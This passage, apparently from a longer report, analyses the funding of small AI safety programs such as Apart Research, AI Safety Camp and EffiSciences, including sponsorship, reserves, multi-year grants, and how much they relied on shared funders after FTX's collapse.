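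Apart could still reach many people through online events, where adding participants is easy but giving useful feedback takes a person's time. A three-day sprint it organized with the French AI safety center CeSIA in September 2026 had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Schipper (2026) recalled in *Eight reports, one bar* that judges had 20 to 30 minutes for each report, including written comments. Judging every entry once would therefore have taken roughly 80 to 120 hours. Schipper judged eight and found that their own standard had slipped by three quarters of a level.

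Company sponsorship can cover part of the cost. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for December 11 to 13, was free to join and had $8,000 in cash prizes. The AI security lab Abarian was helping to organize it. The sponsors included several AI companies, one of which was giving every participant $500 in credits for its platform.

Companies that help with an event also benefit from it. As co-organizer, Abarian could invite the best teams to interviews, and the topic was close to its own research. The interviews are useful to participants looking for work, but this kind of involvement gives companies influence over what newcomers study. Computing credits save teams money but don't help Apart pay its coordinator.

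### Reserves and longer grants

Reserves give an organization time to look for another funder if one turns it down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that also runs programs for newcomers, aims to keep 12 months of reserves. It was seeking $400,000 to maintain that reserve and expand in 2026.

A small program would struggle to save that much. AI Safety Camp's minimal edition cost $58,000, so the camp would have to raise $116,000 to run one edition and save enough for another. If it could save only a tenth of its yearly costs each year, saving enough would take ten years. Grants limited to a single edition often leave nothing to save, and donors may prefer to support a program that looks more urgent.

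Reserves also have to be available when they are needed, which the camp's frozen FTX money was not.

With longer grants, a program has to persuade its funder less often. Suppose again that a funder approves 80% of applications. A program that needs a new grant every year for six years has a 26% chance of getting all six. If each grant lasts two years, it needs only three, and the chance rises to 51%.

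Funders do make such grants, but the known recipients are much larger. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists a two-year grant of about $4.1 million from Open Philanthropy to Epoch, which studies trends in AI. MATS has also received a two-year grant.

A funder takes a greater risk by committing to a new program for longer, because it might have to keep paying if the program gets worse, as Habryka thought AI Safety Camp had. As a compromise, the funder could guarantee the organizers' salaries for two years and decide on the money for participants each year. Longer grants also end eventually, and a program that has grown in the meantime will need an even larger grant next.

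### How much the survivors depended on the same funders

The French organization EffiSciences lost a major funder when FTX collapsed, but quickly found another. Open Philanthropy supported it two months later, in January 2023, and gave another $205,000 that July, according to Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)*. The July grant was for encouraging students to pursue research on existential risks, including AI alignment. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy turned down AI Safety Camp's request to replace its FTX money.

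| Program | Main funders it shared with others | Other known income |
|---|---|---|
| Human-aligned AI Summer School | LTFF | None publicly known |
| Epistea | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn; LTFF for the summer school | Fees and desk memberships |
| Apart Research | Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF | FTX, smaller funders, sponsors and individual donors |
| EffiSciences | Open Philanthropy | FTX |
| AI Safety Camp | LTFF and SFF | FTX and individual donors |

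Every program in the table received money from at least one of the same three sources, so dependence on them can't by itself explain why some programs stopped. The summer school continued with one known funder, while Apart nearly ran out of money despite having at least six. A program's monthly costs, and whether it could manage with less for a while, seem to have mattered more than how many funders it had.

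Small donors gave some programs more independence, but their donations could still be tied to large funders. Until the end of March 2026, the SFF matched donations to AI Safety Camp dollar for dollar, with up to $50,000 still available when the camp advertised the offer. The camp had to find donors to receive the matching money, so it still needed many people who thought it was worth supporting.
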